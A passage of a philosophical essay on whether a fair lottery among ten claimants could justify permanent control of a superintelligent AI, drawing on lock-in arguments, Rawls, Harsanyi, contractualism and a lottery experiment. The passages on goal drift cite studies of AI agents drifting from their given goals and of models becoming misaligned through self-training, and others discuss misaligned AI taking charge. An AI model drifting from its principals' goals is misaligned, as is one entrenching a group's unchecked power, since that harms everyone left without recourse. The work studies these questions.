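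New technology has also changed which values and groups prosper, as printing did when it helped Protestantism spread. Finnveden and colleagues doubt that an invention could let a powerless group overtake an institution that was already far ahead and had as many loyal AI systems as it wanted. They also cite an estimate that natural causes have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of destroying human civilization this century. If that risk stayed constant, civilization would have about a 37% chance of surviving natural disasters for a million years. An AI institution should do better, because the main danger from asteroids and supervolcanoes is years of darkness, which it could survive on nuclear power or stored energy.

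### Long-lasting effects without full lock-in

A control draw could matter permanently even if the winner's goals did not survive intact. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill discusses events that could easily have gone another way and that affect the value of the future for much of civilization's remaining history. He sees no sharp line between such events and lock-in. For example, the United States or China might become dominant after the creation of superintelligence. The resulting government might change a great deal over time, but which country became dominant could still matter in the very long run.

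Space settlement is another example. If star systems are much easier to defend than to conquer, whoever gets one first may be able to keep it indefinitely. Suppose A controls the AI for 50 years, uses it to distribute star systems among A's supporters, and then steps down. B could win the next draw and still be unable to change the distribution.

MacAskill also expects people to gain more control over what comes after them. They might live indefinitely, choose the preferences of the beings they create, or fix their own beliefs so firmly that no evidence could change them. A dictatorship that could design its citizens would not need to watch them, because they would sincerely support it. Replacing the regime might remain physically possible, but nobody with the power to do so would want to. The nine losers would be in much the same position whether A's successors were unable or just unwilling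 to change course.

Control need not be secure from the start either. MacAskill describes a world government whose leaders can probably hold on for ten years, use those years to secure another 20, use the 20 to secure another 40, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". If A has a 90% chance of surviving every stage, A has a 35% chance of surviving ten stages, or 10,230 years, but will eventually lose power. If the risk instead halves at every stage, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, A has about an 81% chance of never losing power. The last realistic opportunity for another draw could therefore come early, when A's position still looks temporary.

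MacAskill is not certain that any of this will happen. He expects the variance in how valuable the future might be to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or AI taking power from humans, so most of the variance would remain.

### Would power remain contested?

Finnveden and colleagues argue that very stable institutions are feasible, but they make no general claim that people will build them. Perhaps almost nobody would choose to set up an institution they could not change later. The claim about millions of years also assumes that most of the world's economic and military powers agree to create the institution and give it the means to defend itself. A draw among ten claimants would not meet this condition unless the ten together held that much power or the rest of the world went along with the draw. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours judges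 in *Stable totalitarianism: an overview* that a permanent totalitarian regime is not particularly likely, because it would have to overcome serious technical problems and resistance at home and abroad.

In his 2022 review *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, the economist Robin Hanson objected that an immortal AI need not take over the world. He noted that people long thought individual bacteria were immortal, yet bacteria compete all the time. He thought MacAskill's argument depended on a single AI improving so quickly that it overtook everyone else, which he considered unlikely. He added that even a power that dominated Earth would probably meet alien competitors in about a billion years, but that would be too late to help most of the nine losers.

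The AI researcher Beren Millidge raised a similar doubt in his keynote at the Post-AGI Workshop in December 2025. He compared a future with one supreme AI to a future in which perhaps trillions of AIs compete. In nature, when a species becomes very common, other species benefit more from specialising in countering it, which limits its advantage. Millidge expects something similar among AIs, because weaker AIs could form a coalition against the strongest one, which would not necessarily be stronger than all the others combined.

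But Millidge also acknowledges that AI could remove an old limit on concentrated power. A pharaoh had to send generals and tax collectors who might keep the land or money for themselves, whereas an AI could send exact copies of itself and stay in constant contact with them. He concedes that competing AIs might merge irreversibly until only one was left.

Competition would not necessarily keep the future open to change. MacAskill points out that if defence were easy enough, several powers could each hold their territory indefinitely. Each could use AI to make its own constitution permanent, and the powers could design their military AIs to enforce their treaties with one another.

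These doubts are more about how the world might reach a draw for control of AI than about what would follow it. The ten-way case assumes a single AI powerful enough to decide nearly everything. If Hanson and Millidge are right and no such AI appears, the winner would control one system among many, and would have much less power for much less time. Much of their argument no longer applies if such an AI does appear, and Hanson himself warns that central powers strong enough to limit competition could make values permanent.

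The longest time spans also matter less here than they do to MacAskill. Unless human lifespans increase greatly, a century of uncontested control would be permanent for nearly every adult claimant alive at the time of the draw. A critic who argues that the losers would get another chance therefore has to show that control would probably change hands within decades, not just raise doubts about whether it would last trillions of years.

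### Would the AI's goals drift?

Hanson also denied that immortality would keep values stable. Firms, cities and nations can outlive any person, but their values change, and software changes too. The obvious reply is that none of these can bring back its original version to settle disputes. MacAskill compares reloading the first AI to consulting the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton about the US Constitution.

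*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents keep the goals they are given. The researchers told agents to maximise a fictional fund's profits, then pressured them to favour companies with low emissions. Apart from the older GPT-4o-mini, the models showed almost no drift over 30 steps. When the models took over from GPT-4o-mini after it had drifted, several, including Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, continued in the wrong direction. Only GPT-5.1 consistently resisted drift across the tests.

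This is limited evidence about systems meant to last for centuries, because the models are much weaker than today's best and their goal was an instruction in a prompt, not a settled value. Still, the same models that kept to their goal after a clean start departed from it when they inherited a bad record. That gives some support for frequent resets, but it also suggests that work requiring a long memory is risky.

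Resets help less if the AI itself has to improve. *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that well-behaved models can become misaligned through repeated training on their own outputs, even when those outputs are safe. The survey *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) finds that proofs about preserving goals apply to idealised agents under specific conditions, and leaves open whether the goals of real systems would survive many successive revisions. A holder with no rivals could avoid this drift by refusing to improve its AI any further, but one who had to keep up with competitors could not, so drift is a greater obstacle to lasting control if power is still contested.

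Heylighen (2026) argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that people are unaware of many of the values they rely on, and that the values they can name conflict in ways that no formula captures. Nobody could therefore write down a complete specification for an AI to preserve. This is a strong objection to storing A's goals as a list of rules or a mathematical function, but a weaker one to Finnveden and colleagues' proposal to store a mind that can judge new cases. Heylighen himself thinks that language models absorb human values implicitly from text.

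Hanson returned to the subject in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025), a response to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that an AI's eventual goals would be unpredictable and almost certainly hostile to human interests. Hanson doubts that the beginning is people's only chance to influence an AI. They might instead have a long period in which to respond to its behaviour and reward what they like. If so, the losers of a control draw might still influence the AI afterwards, but only if the winner let them help correct it.

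Competition between several powers might give B some influence again, and A's death might lead to another draw. But if the AI gradually stopped serving A's goals, that drift alone would not make it more likely to serve B's. Finnveden and colleagues expect that a failure to solve alignment would probably leave misaligned AI in charge, in which case A would lose control without any of the other nine gaining it.

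## Whether permanence weakens the case from equal chances

Suppose that the winner of the ten-way draw could keep control permanently. The nine losers might object that the permanent prize made the draw less fair. Or they might accept that the draw was fair but say that nobody should have held it, because something else mattered more. These objections are easy to confuse. The second could apply to a hospital that stops to draw lots among its emergency patients, which may treat them all fairly but still do wrong if some die while they wait.

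The first objection attacks the equal-chances defence itself. The second leaves it standing but denies that it settles what the ten should do.

### No later draws to even out the results

The simplest complaint is that a permanent draw is less fair than an ordinary lottery, because people can accept losing when their wins and losses roughly balance over many draws, and a permanent draw happens only once.

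One reply is that the equal-chances defence never relied on the long run. If two people toss a coin for the last seat in a lifeboat, nobody thinks the fairness of the toss depends on later tosses. On Broome's account, the loser's equal chance was her substitute for the seat, and she had it in full before the coin landed.

But people rarely face just one lottery. Someone who loses a draw for a school place will have other chances in life, and that may be part of why she accepts the result. The nineteenth-century economist Francis Edgeworth defended utilitarianism with a similar idea, which Rawls (1999) rejects in *A Theory of Justice*. Edgeworth thought that if a government maximised total welfare in every decision, each person would lose by some and gain by others, and would probably do best in the end.

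Rawls replies that this requires many separate decisions, each with small and temporary effects. People would also have to move between social positions at random and live long enough for gains and losses to average out. These are close to the conditions that make repeated lotteries even out, and Rawls thinks no real society meets them. Abolishing an old tariff on imported food, for example, may permanently change the relative positions of landowners and industrial workers.

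People already live with large inequalities that never even out, such as the families and talents they were born with, and this partly undermines the complaint. But Rawls concludes that an argument from averaging can justify a principle only for lesser questions of policy. He does not conclude that lasting inequalities need no further defence. Control of a superintelligent AI is not a lesser question, and whoever had it could also decide how to allocate school places and kidneys from then on. If control accounted for 90% of the stakes in everything the ten care about, all their other lotteries together could not raise the effective number of draws above 1/0.9², or about 1.2.

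There is some historical evidence that people accept a lottery more readily when they expect later draws. In fourteenth-century Florence, officials drew the names of the city's government from bags every two months. Elster suggests that the belief "my turn may come" kept many citizens from making trouble, including some whom a committee had secretly rejected. He sees a related advantage in lottery voting (random dictatorship used for elections), because no minority would be permanently unrepresented. Both advantages depend on repetition. After a permanent draw, nine of the ten know that their turn will never come. Still, the Florentine case is about what kept people quiet, and some of them stayed quiet only because they didn't know they had been rejected.

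The lack of later draws therefore doesn't make a permanent draw less fair than a coin toss for a kidney, because the loser of the toss may also have no later chance. It does make the draw less fair than a series of draws would have been, if a series was possible and equal results matter at all.

### Agreements with no second chance

Rawls also gives a reason to treat permanent choices differently from temporary ones. He asks which principles of justice people would choose for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", where they don't know their own class, talents, aims or generation. He argues that they would first secure equal basic liberties, and then allow social and economic inequalities only if these benefited everyone, especially the worst off. They would choose these principles over simply maximising average welfare.

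He argues, in part, that people behind the veil should not gamble as if they were equally likely to turn out to be anybody, because they have no evidence that they are. This part of his argument does not apply to a control draw, where every claimant knows that the chance of winning is 1 in 10.

Another part does apply. Rawls holds that people can make an agreement in good faith only if they could keep to it even in the worst case. He calls the difficulty of doing so the strains of commitment, and he thinks it is especially serious behind the veil because the agreement is "final and made in perpetuity, there is no second chance". Applied to the ten claimants, the argument would be:

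1. The claimants can agree to a draw in good faith only if each of them could honour its worst result.
2. The worst result of a permanent draw is to live for good under an AI that serves aims one cannot accept.
3. At least some of the ten could not honour that result.
4. So the ten cannot all agree to a permanent draw in good faith.

Permanence matters most in the third step. B might put up with a year under C's religious law, knowing it would end, but be unable to promise to accept it for life. If B would rebel, A's ticket is worth less than it seems. As in Henning's case of the annulled toss, a chance is real only if people treat the result as binding. If the losers would fight any winner, none of the ten ever had a 10% chance of undisputed control. An AI that could suppress every rebellion would make the result binding, but it would also make the losers' promises irrelevant.

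Harsanyi, whose utilitarianism Diamond's example challenged, thought Rawls was far too cautious. In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality*, Harsanyi (1975) attacks maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. He imagines someone in New York who can take a dull job there or a much better one in Chicago, but only by flying to Chicago at once. Since the plane might crash, under maximin she must stay in New York, however safe the flight and however good the job. Harsanyi thinks people behind the veil should instead assume an equal chance of being anyone and maximise their expected utility, which would lead them to choose the society with the highest average welfare.

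Rawls later answered that maximin was meant for the large institutions of society, not small decisions like a doctor's. Harsanyi found this astonishing and asked how many people a situation would have to involve before the basic principles of morality changed. He could also have asked how many years a result would have to last before they changed.

Suppose permanent control is worth 100 to A, life under any of the other nine is worth 40, and leaving the AI switched off is worth 45. The draw is worth 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 40 = 46, so the expected-utility rule narrowly favours the draw. Maximin favours leaving the AI switched off, because 45 is better than the draw's worst outcome, 40.

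Harsanyi's objection is less persuasive here than in his own example. He thinks it irrational to let a very unlikely misfortune decide everything, but each claimant has a 90% chance of losing the control draw. He also argues that an overly cautious choice would give everyone except the worst off a fair complaint against the ancestors who made it. But with the numbers above, switching the AI off would leave nine claimants better off than the draw would and only one worse off.

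*The Strains of Commitment*, a chapter on this part of Rawls's theory, explains that the argument about good faith is independent of maximin, so refuting maximin would not refute it. People behind the veil must reject any principle that might require some people to bear intolerable burdens, regardless of how they should choose under uncertainty.

Maximising expected utility also does not generally favour a permanent draw over repeated ones. In the earlier example of a century of control, suppose each claimant cares only about how many years she gets. The table shows how many guaranteed years she would value as highly as taking part in the draws.

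| How the claimant values control | One draw for 100 years | 100 draws for one year each |
|---|---|---|
| Every year counts equally | 10 years | 10 years |
| Each extra year counts for less (value is the square root of years held) | 1 year | about 9.8 years |
| Every year counts equally, but the claimant is cautious about risk | 1 year | about 8.3 years |

The first two rows use expected utility, as Harsanyi recommends. The third values a gamble at the average result of trying it twice independently and keeping the worse outcome. This resembles the approach of the philosopher Lara Buchak, whose version of utilitarianism is more cautious than Harsanyi's but less cautious than maximin. *Avoiding Risks Behind the Veil of Ignorance* argues that Buchak's theory fails for the question Rawls asked, but a claimant can be cautious on her own behalf without accepting that theory.

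Some claimants would prefer a single permanent draw. If C's religious law is worthless unless it lasts the whole century, a single draw gives C a 10% chance of success, while yearly draws give C almost none. So the ten might not agree that permanence makes the draw a worse gamble.

According to Moehler (2018), Rawls and Harsanyi disagree because their moral ideals conflict, not because either made a technical mistake. More arithmetic will therefore not settle the disagreement. Harsanyi wants an impersonal standard that combines everyone's welfare, while Rawls wants terms that each separate person could accept.

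Rawls does allow people to take great risks on behalf of their descendants if there is no way to avoid them, or if the likely gains are so large that refusing would seem irresponsible. That would probably allow a coin toss for a kidney, where one patient has to go without. It might even allow a permanent control draw if the only alternative were war. But if the ten could agree on limited terms instead, a permanent draw would be unjust as well as unwise on Rawls's view, because it would expose them to a burden that nobody had to risk.

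### A small chance of disaster

Elster finds several advantages in lottery voting but rejects it, partly because it might put a "lunatic fringe" in power. He considers that risk unacceptable even if it is very small. He notes that people worry about nuclear accidents with a probability of about 1 in 10 million, and that a political accident could do much more damage. If J is a fanatic, the ten-way draw gives J a 1 in 10 chance of control, a million times Elster's figure for nuclear accidents.

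How heavily this argument counts against a permanent draw depends on how quickly J could do the damage. If one year is enough, repeated yearly draws are more dangerous, because J has a 65% chance of winning at least one of ten and a 99.5% chance of winning at least one of fifty, compared with 10% in a single draw. If J needs five years in a row, a permanent draw is more dangerous, because J still has a 10% chance of winning it but less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of winning five consecutive terms in a century of yearly draws.

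One defence of the draw is that every way of settling who controls the AI has some risk of disaster. Elections have brought fanatics to power, and a fight among the ten would favour whoever was most ruthless. The 10% risk counts against the draw only if the alternatives are safer.

The ten could also screen the candidates. In Florence, a committee of 144 voted secretly on each nominee, and only the names of those with two-thirds support went into the bags. But the existing government had appointed most of the committee, so screening gave the people already in power some control over who came next. If the prize were permanent, no later draw could correct a biased selection.

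Elster has a deeper doubt about lotteries, which he illustrates with a puzzle by the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg. A captain, an old man with a broken shoulder and a strong young man are in a boat that will sink unless one of them goes overboard. The captain must stay to navigate. The remaining two have an 80% chance of survival if the old man goes, and a 50% chance if the young man goes. A lottery that keeps the old man aboard 8 times in 13 gives him and the young man the same overall chance of survival, 4/13 or about 31%.

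Elster doubts that equalising the chances this way protects the old man, since whoever loses the lottery drowns. Citing Broome, he writes that expected welfare "is not any kind of good at all". He would rather maximise total welfare while keeping each person above a minimum, and he thinks a guaranteed minimum makes clearer sense for actual welfare than for expected welfare.

If he is right, the nine losers of a control draw gain nothing of value from taking part. But the same is true of a patient who loses a coin toss for a kidney, so his objection applies to the equal-chances defence in general, not to permanence in particular. His idea of a minimum is more useful to the ten, because limits on what the winner may do to the losers would guard against both fast and slow disasters.

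If J's claim is equal to the others', the risk of disaster does not make the draw less fair, but it can outweigh fairness.

### What others can tell the losers

According to Spiekermann, whoever chooses a lottery owes the loser the best available reason to accept the result, so it matters that the chooser can truthfully tell her, "you could easily have won". For this to be true, the same person must have been able to win, and a small change must have been enough to reverse the result. The person who would then have won must also be psychologically similar to the loser as she is now. The reason should be equally strong for every possible loser.

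Spiekermann's Coin Toss, in which a coin toss decides between two candidates, meets all these conditions. His University Lottery, in which old university admission numbers decide between two people decades later, fails the similarity condition, because a loser who had drawn a winning number would have become a rather different person. Spiekermann considers University Lottery worse than Coin Toss because it gives whoever loses a weaker reason to accept the result, but he does not consider it unfair, because it treats both people alike.

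Henning's work suggests an objection. Suppose you and another person need to be rescued, and the rescuer, who can save only one of you, has already written down a name. If you think the name is equally likely to be yours or the other person's, a coin toss would not improve your prospects, so Henning sees no reason for you to prefer a toss. Spiekermann could agree that it would not improve your prospects, since his concern is what the rescuer can truthfully say to you afterwards.

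Spiekermann's view also depends on the coin being unpredictable. He argues that a fair toss involves a real chance, even if physical laws determine the outcome, because no human could ever gather enough information to predict it. A superintelligent AI might be able to predict it. That would be a reason for the ten to use a quantum device, which he already thinks may be the best kind of lottery.

Spiekermann does not discuss prizes that last for decades, so what follows applies his view to a new case. The day after the control draw, A can truthfully tell B, "you could easily have won". Fifty years later, the claim is much less convincing. A version of B who had won would have spent half a century directing the most powerful system in the world, and might have little in common with the B who lost.

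It isn't obvious that permanence matters. The winner and loser of a kidney lottery or a job lottery also lead different lives afterwards, and we don't usually think that a fair draw becomes less fair as time passes. B received the good reason she was owed when the ten held the draw.

The answer depends largely on whether permanent control is one good or many. If it is one good, the ten allocated it all at once, as in Coin Toss. If each year of control is a separate good, A's right to control the AI in year 50 depends on a result from long ago, as in University Lottery. Treating each year as a separate good seems better if a fresh draw would have been possible in year 50, because somebody then chose to rely on the old result. If the technology made a second draw impossible from the start, treating control as one good seems better, and B has no new complaint under Spiekermann's theory.

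### People born after the draw

People born after the draw were not entered in it, so nobody can truthfully tell them that they could easily have won. Unless lifespans increase greatly, they would probably be a majority of the population within fifty years.

Later generations have a further problem, which resembles another of Spiekermann's cases, Asymmetric Conception. Y gets a good if he was conceived on an even-numbered date, and otherwise Z gets it. If Y loses, he could never have won, because a child conceived on a different day would almost certainly have come from a different sperm and been a different person. The winner's decisions about AI would similarly affect who meets whom and when they have children. If A wins, most people born some generations later would never have existed if B had won instead.

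They usually cannot complain that another result would have been better for them, since they would then never have been born. But the equal-chances defence does not help A either, because it justifies the draw to people who had an equal chance of winning, and these people had no chance.

A might reply, correctly, that everyone is born under laws that earlier generations made. But later generations can usually change those laws, and MacAskill and other writers on lock-in worry about a world in which they cannot.

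Rawls's veil gives a way to take later people into account. The people behind it do not know their generation, so they must choose principles that they would be "prepared to live with whatever generation they turn out to belong to". Suppose A's rule lasts 1,000 years, about 8 billion people are alive at the start, and 130 million more are born each year, close to the present rate. About 138 billion people would then live under A's rule, and 94% of them would have been born too late for the draw. Someone who might be any of these people would probably think much less of a permanent draw than the ten claimants do.

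The claimants could perhaps add an eleventh ticket for a trustee, who would direct the AI on behalf of people not yet born. This would at least stop the draw from ignoring those people, but it is hard to say how many tickets the trustee should have. One ticket would give the trustee a 9% chance of winning. Allocating tickets by the number of people represented would raise that to 94% in the example above, making the draw close to a formality.

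The trustee would also have to guess what later people will want, even though the winner may greatly influence their values. If the trustee lost, A could tell later people only that somebody acting for them could easily have won. That is a weaker reason than A could give the original nine, especially if the trustee understood later people badly. Proxies make more sense if the claimants are lasting communities, since someone born into B's community might accept that her side had a chance. Proxies do less for someone who leaves that community or grows up outside all ten.

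Spiekermann holds that a lottery is unfair if it gives one possible loser a stronger reason to accept the result than it gives another with an equal claim. Applied to later generations, this view would make a permanent draw unfair, because the original nine have a good reason to accept the result and people born afterwards do not. The same conclusion follows without his whole theory if people born later have equal claims to a say in what the AI does during their own lives. A temporary draw avoids most of the problem if they can take part in future draws.

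### Judging the draw by prospects or results

The remaining dispute is among contractualists, who judge an action by whether the person acting can justify it to each individual it affects. They compare individual complaints one at a time instead of adding them up. They disagree about whether a person's complaint should depend on their prospects beforehand (ex ante) or on how things turn out for them (ex post).

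Johann Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and Social Risk*, defends the ex ante view with an example about vaccines. A virus will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. The first vaccine saves all of them but permanently paralyses one leg of each child. The second gives each child a 999 in 1,000 chance of full health and a 1 in 1,000 chance of death. Frick thinks choosing the second vaccine is permissible because it gives every child the better prospect. Many ex post contractualists disagree because about 1,000 children will almost certainly die under the second vaccine, and each has a much stronger complaint than a child with a paralysed leg.

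The two views also differ about permanent control. One draw for a century of control and 100 yearly draws give each claimant the same expected years in control, so an ex ante contractualist who counts expected years sees no difference in fairness. But the single draw leaves nine claimants with nothing, whereas yearly draws would almost certainly give everyone some years, so an ex post contractualist would say that permanence makes the draw less fair.

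Marc Fleurbaey and Alex Voorhoeve support the ex post view in *Decide as You Would with Full Information!* (2013). They argue that if you know which option you would prefer once you had all the facts, you should choose that option now. Someone who cares about equal results can't know in advance who will win the permanent draw, but she knows that whoever wins, she would rather have divided control over the century more evenly.

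This does not mean that the ex post view always prefers many small, independent risks to one large one. Repeated draws spread gains and losses over time among the same ten people. Independent risks to different people do not even out in this way, because each person either suffers the harm or escapes it.

| Arrangement | Each person's prospect | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| One draw for a century of control | 10% chance of 100 years | One person gets everything and nine get nothing |
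| 100 yearly draws | 10 years on average | Everyone gets some years |
| One disaster that would affect everyone | 10% risk of harm | Probably nobody suffers, but possibly everyone does |
| A separate risk for each person in a large population | 10% risk of harm | About a tenth of the population suffers |

In *Contractualism and Aggregation* (1998), Sophia Reibetanz argues that a harm should count in full if we know that somebody will suffer it, even if we don't know who. By this standard, the separate risks in the last row justify a full-strength complaint because some people will almost certainly suffer, while a shared disaster does not because it will probably never happen. An ex ante contractualist would treat the two alike, since each person has a 10% risk either way. So neither view explains why the risk of J winning should worry us more than separate risks of the same size. The worry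 seems to come from how many people would suffer together and from the lack of anyone left to help them recover, and contractualists have trouble taking account of either.

Both views have drawbacks as accounts of risk. If ex post complaints always counted in full, they could rule out many useful projects that are almost certain to kill a few people. Spiekermann rejects this version because it gives losers a veto merely for having lost and strongly favours the status quo. He thinks people are owed reasons after the event, but that these reasons can refer to the chances they had beforehand.

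The ex ante view, however, may support permanent control less than it first appears to. Frick holds that when an action has several stages, the person acting must be able to justify each stage given what is known by then. Before the draw, A can point to B's 10% chance. At the start of the second year, everyone knows that B has lost. If A could step down and allow another draw, A would have to justify staying in terms B could accept then, and B's earlier chance may no longer be enough. If another draw were impossible or would do serious damage, A would have a better justification for staying.

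If repeated draws have no drawbacks, the ten do not have to settle this dispute, because ex post contractualists favour repeated draws and ex ante contractualists do not object to them. The dispute matters if changing control is wasteful. Suppose handovers take so much time that yearly draws leave each claimant with an average of 9 useful years instead of 10. An ex ante contractualist who counts expected years would then choose the permanent draw, while an ex post contractualist would still choose yearly draws, accepting fewer useful years in total so that nine people do not end up with nothing.

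## Whether the losers of a fair draw may ask for another

Suppose the ten hold the permanent draw, A wins, and someone proposes drawing again. Nine claimants now have no control and would have a 10% chance of it in a new draw. If everyone voted to maximize their own chance of control, the proposal would pass by nine votes to one, as it would after every later draw. Anyone who thinks a fair draw should settle the matter has to explain why the first draw should settle it rather than a later one.

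### The parent and the treat

The economist Mark Machina raised this problem with a family example in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty* (1989), and *When Fair Isn't Fair* (Andreoni, Aydin and colleagues, 2020) retells it. A mother has two children, Abby and Ben, and one treat that she can't divide. She would rather toss a coin than give the treat to either child outright, as most people would in Diamond's kidney case. She tosses, and Abby wins. Ben points out that his mother could toss again instead of giving Abby the treat, and that she has just shown she prefers tossing. If she acts on that preference, she will toss again after every toss, and neither child will ever get the treat. She refuses, saying, "sorry kid, you had your chance."

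Her answer sounds right, but it conflicts with a common principle of rational choice. Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency* (2025), discuss three principles that bear on such cases:

- Consequentialism: a choice should depend only on what could still happen after it. (Decision theorists use the word for this rule about sequences of choices, not for the moral theory of the same name.)
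- Reduction: a person should value a plan exactly as she values the one-off choice it amounts to.
- Dynamic consistency: a person should carry out the plan she chose at the start.

The mother cannot follow all three while she strictly prefers a toss. By Reduction, a plan to toss once and give the treat to the winner is better than giving it to Abby outright. After the toss she has the same options as before, so Consequentialism requires the same choice, which is to toss again and abandon her plan.

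### Reasons to stop after one toss

Machina defended the mother's answer. He held that the risk Ben bore still matters after the coin lands, so fairness requires nothing more once Ben has had a fair chance. The mother gives up Consequentialism, because her choice now depends on a toss that is over. Decision theorists call someone who sticks to her original plan like this a resolute chooser.

Bradley and Stefánsson think the past toss should count because a chance of a good can be a benefit in itself, and the mother gave both children that benefit before the coin landed. If she tosses again because Abby won, she takes back part of Abby's benefit. Abby's overall chance falls to ½ × ½ = ¼, and Ben's rises to ¾. Likewise, if the ten claimants draw again only because A won, A's overall chance falls from 10% to 1%, and everyone else's rises to 11%.

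This arithmetic is an objection only to one-sided repetition. If the mother would toss again whoever won, each child still has a chance of ½, and the first toss decides nothing. She would then owe the children a reason why the second toss should count when the first did not. Bradley and Stefánsson mention another explanation, that Abby owns the treat once she has won it. That rules out both kinds of repetition, but it assumes that the first toss was binding, which Ben disputes.

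Some decision theorists reject resolute choice, and Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) has a chapter against it. *Dynamic Consistency Implies Approximately Expected Utility Preferences* (Border and Segal 1994) raises another problem for Machina. It shows that if someone's preferences are smooth and dynamically consistent in Machina's sense, they come very close to expected utility after a very unlikely event. Someone who maximises expected utility sees no advantage in tossing a coin between equally good outcomes. So if something very improbable happened to the family, the mother would almost stop caring whether she tossed a coin for the next treat. It is hard to see why fairness between her children should depend on whether something improbable had happened.

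The mother could instead decide that only outcomes count. If it is equally good for Abby or Ben to have the treat, she has no reason of fairness to toss a second time, but she had none to toss the first time either. This is Harsanyi's position. It satisfies all three principles but gives up the judgement that the toss was better than simply choosing a child. For the ten claimants, that would be a serious loss. The nine losers would have no reason of fairness to ask for another draw, but the first draw could no longer be defended on the ground that it gave everyone an equal chance, since appointing A without a draw would have been just as good.

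The mother could also bind herself in advance, perhaps by asking a neighbour to toss the coin and hand over the treat at once. She can then keep both her preference for tossing and Consequentialism. But she gives up dynamic consistency, because she would abandon her plan if nothing stopped her.

Bradley and Stefánsson describe someone who foresees this problem and cannot bind herself to the result. She can give a good to one person outright or toss a coin between two others, though the winner would benefit slightly less. She prefers the toss because it spreads the chances. Once the coin has landed, the chances are gone, and she would rather give the good to the first person, who would benefit more. Since she knows this beforehand, she never tosses. Bradley and Stefánsson find this too pessimistic, because people often toss coins and stick to the result.

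Ben won't get a second toss because the first was binding, but that gives him no reason to think the result was fair. Similarly, if the AI obeyed A from the moment of the draw, the nine losers would have no practical way to get another, but they would still lack a reason to think the result was fair.

### Judging the process before and the outcome after

In *Process Fairness and Dynamic Consistency*, Trautmann and Wakker (2010) describe the mother's problem as a conflict between process fairness and outcome fairness, which correspond to ex ante and ex post fairness. They argue that if the two conflict, anyone who cares about process fairness must give up either Consequentialism or dynamic consistency.

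They illustrate this with a game in which a random device proposes how to divide a pie between two players. One player, the responder, can accept the division or reject it, in which case both get nothing. Suppose the device is equally likely to offer the responder the whole pie or none of it, and it offers none. Under outcome fairness, she has reason to reject, since she loses nothing by doing so and the players end up equal. But she should accept under process fairness, because she had an equal chance of getting the whole pie. B would face much the same choice if B could disable the AI after losing the control draw.

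Trautmann and Wakker expect many people to judge a draw by its process beforehand, when they see every possible result, and by its outcome afterwards, when the actual result is most vivid. Trautmann and Wakker suggest that organisations can prevent such reversals. For example, a firm can't give everyone the interesting project, but a contract can keep an employee in her job through the dull ones if the arrangement is good for her in the long run. This works only because more projects will follow, so it would not help after a draw that settled control of AI permanently.

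### An experiment on changing one's mind

Andreoni and colleagues tested whether people really switch in experiments with 702 subjects at the University of California, San Diego, who each received $15 for a session of about 45 minutes. Subjects allocated lottery tickets between two poor families in Kenya, and the family holding the winning ticket received a $10 donation. A computer had already allocated ten of the 20 tickets, and subjects allocated the other ten. They saw photographs of 16 possible recipients but didn't know which two were involved, so they had no reason to favour either family.

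Suppose the computer gives eight tickets to the first family and two to the second. The subject can equalize their chances by giving two of her own ten tickets to the first and eight to the second, which is fair ex ante. She then learns that one of her tickets has won, but not which one. The second family now has an 80% chance of the prize. The subject can equalize the remaining chances by giving each family five of her tickets. Andreoni and colleagues call this fair ex post, though only one family can get the money. But if she always switches to an even split when one of her tickets wins, the first family's overall chance is 8/20 + ½ × ½ = 65%.

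In the four main versions of the experiment, subjects did not know in advance that they could revise these choices. By far the most common pattern, in 44.3% of cases, was to choose the ex ante fair allocation and then switch to the ex post fair one. In another 17.2%, subjects chose the ex ante fair allocation and kept it. Subjects who had practised both kinds of decision switched about as often as those who had not.

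One round was close to Ben's request. The computer gave all ten of its tickets to one family, so a subject who wanted equal chances had to give all ten of hers to the other. When she learned that one of her tickets had won, she knew which family had won. Dividing her tickets equally then was the same as tossing the coin again. In the version for which Andreoni and colleagues report the figure, subjects revised about 68% of their choices in this round, roughly as often as in the other rounds.

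The subjects weren't choosing carelessly. In a separate test, Andreoni and colleagues offered to increase the prize if the subject moved all her tickets to the family she had favoured less. Subjects refused an extra 10 cents 75% of the time and an extra $5 on the $10 prize 47% of the time.

The switching has two possible explanations. Subjects may want overall chances to be equal but give in to a different feeling once they know more. If so, they should welcome a way to stop themselves from switching. Alternatively, they may follow a simple rule, such as evening things out whenever luck has made people unequal, and see no conflict in applying it both before and after the draw.

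To test the first explanation, Andreoni and colleagues let 72 subjects make four decisions with a chance to revise, and then four more in which they could give up that chance. Subjects gave it up 41% of the time, insisted on keeping it 30% of the time, and otherwise did not care. The 41% is weak evidence that subjects wanted protection from themselves, because those most likely to give up the chance had never revised anything, and many of them probably just wanted to avoid entering their choices twice. Subjects who had always switched from ex ante to ex post fairness in the first four decisions gave it up only 17% of the time and insisted on keeping it more than half the time. When subjects insisted on keeping the chance, they used it 85% of the time.

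Andreoni and colleagues asked another 46 subjects, after they had allocated their tickets, to plan what to do with those tickets if one of them turned out to be the winner. Because each ticket matters only if it wins, a subject who cared about overall chances should have repeated the original allocation. Only 16% of the plans kept overall chances equal, while 57% divided the subject's tickets equally.

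Andreoni and colleagues conclude that some people want to prevent their own reversals, but the most common attitude is a stable preference for a simple rule of equal treatment. They call the rule naive because applying it at each stage leaves the overall chances unequal. None of the subjects mentioned this tension when explaining their choices, and some wrote that their reasons for revising were the same as before.

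They also warn that in public policy, voters may support equal opportunity at first and then undo its effects once they can see who has lost. For example, it may seem fair to offer everyone insurance at a fair price while they are healthy. When some people decline it and then fall ill, it may also seem fair to make insurers cover them cheaply, which gives healthy people less reason to buy insurance.

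### What a $10 prize cannot show

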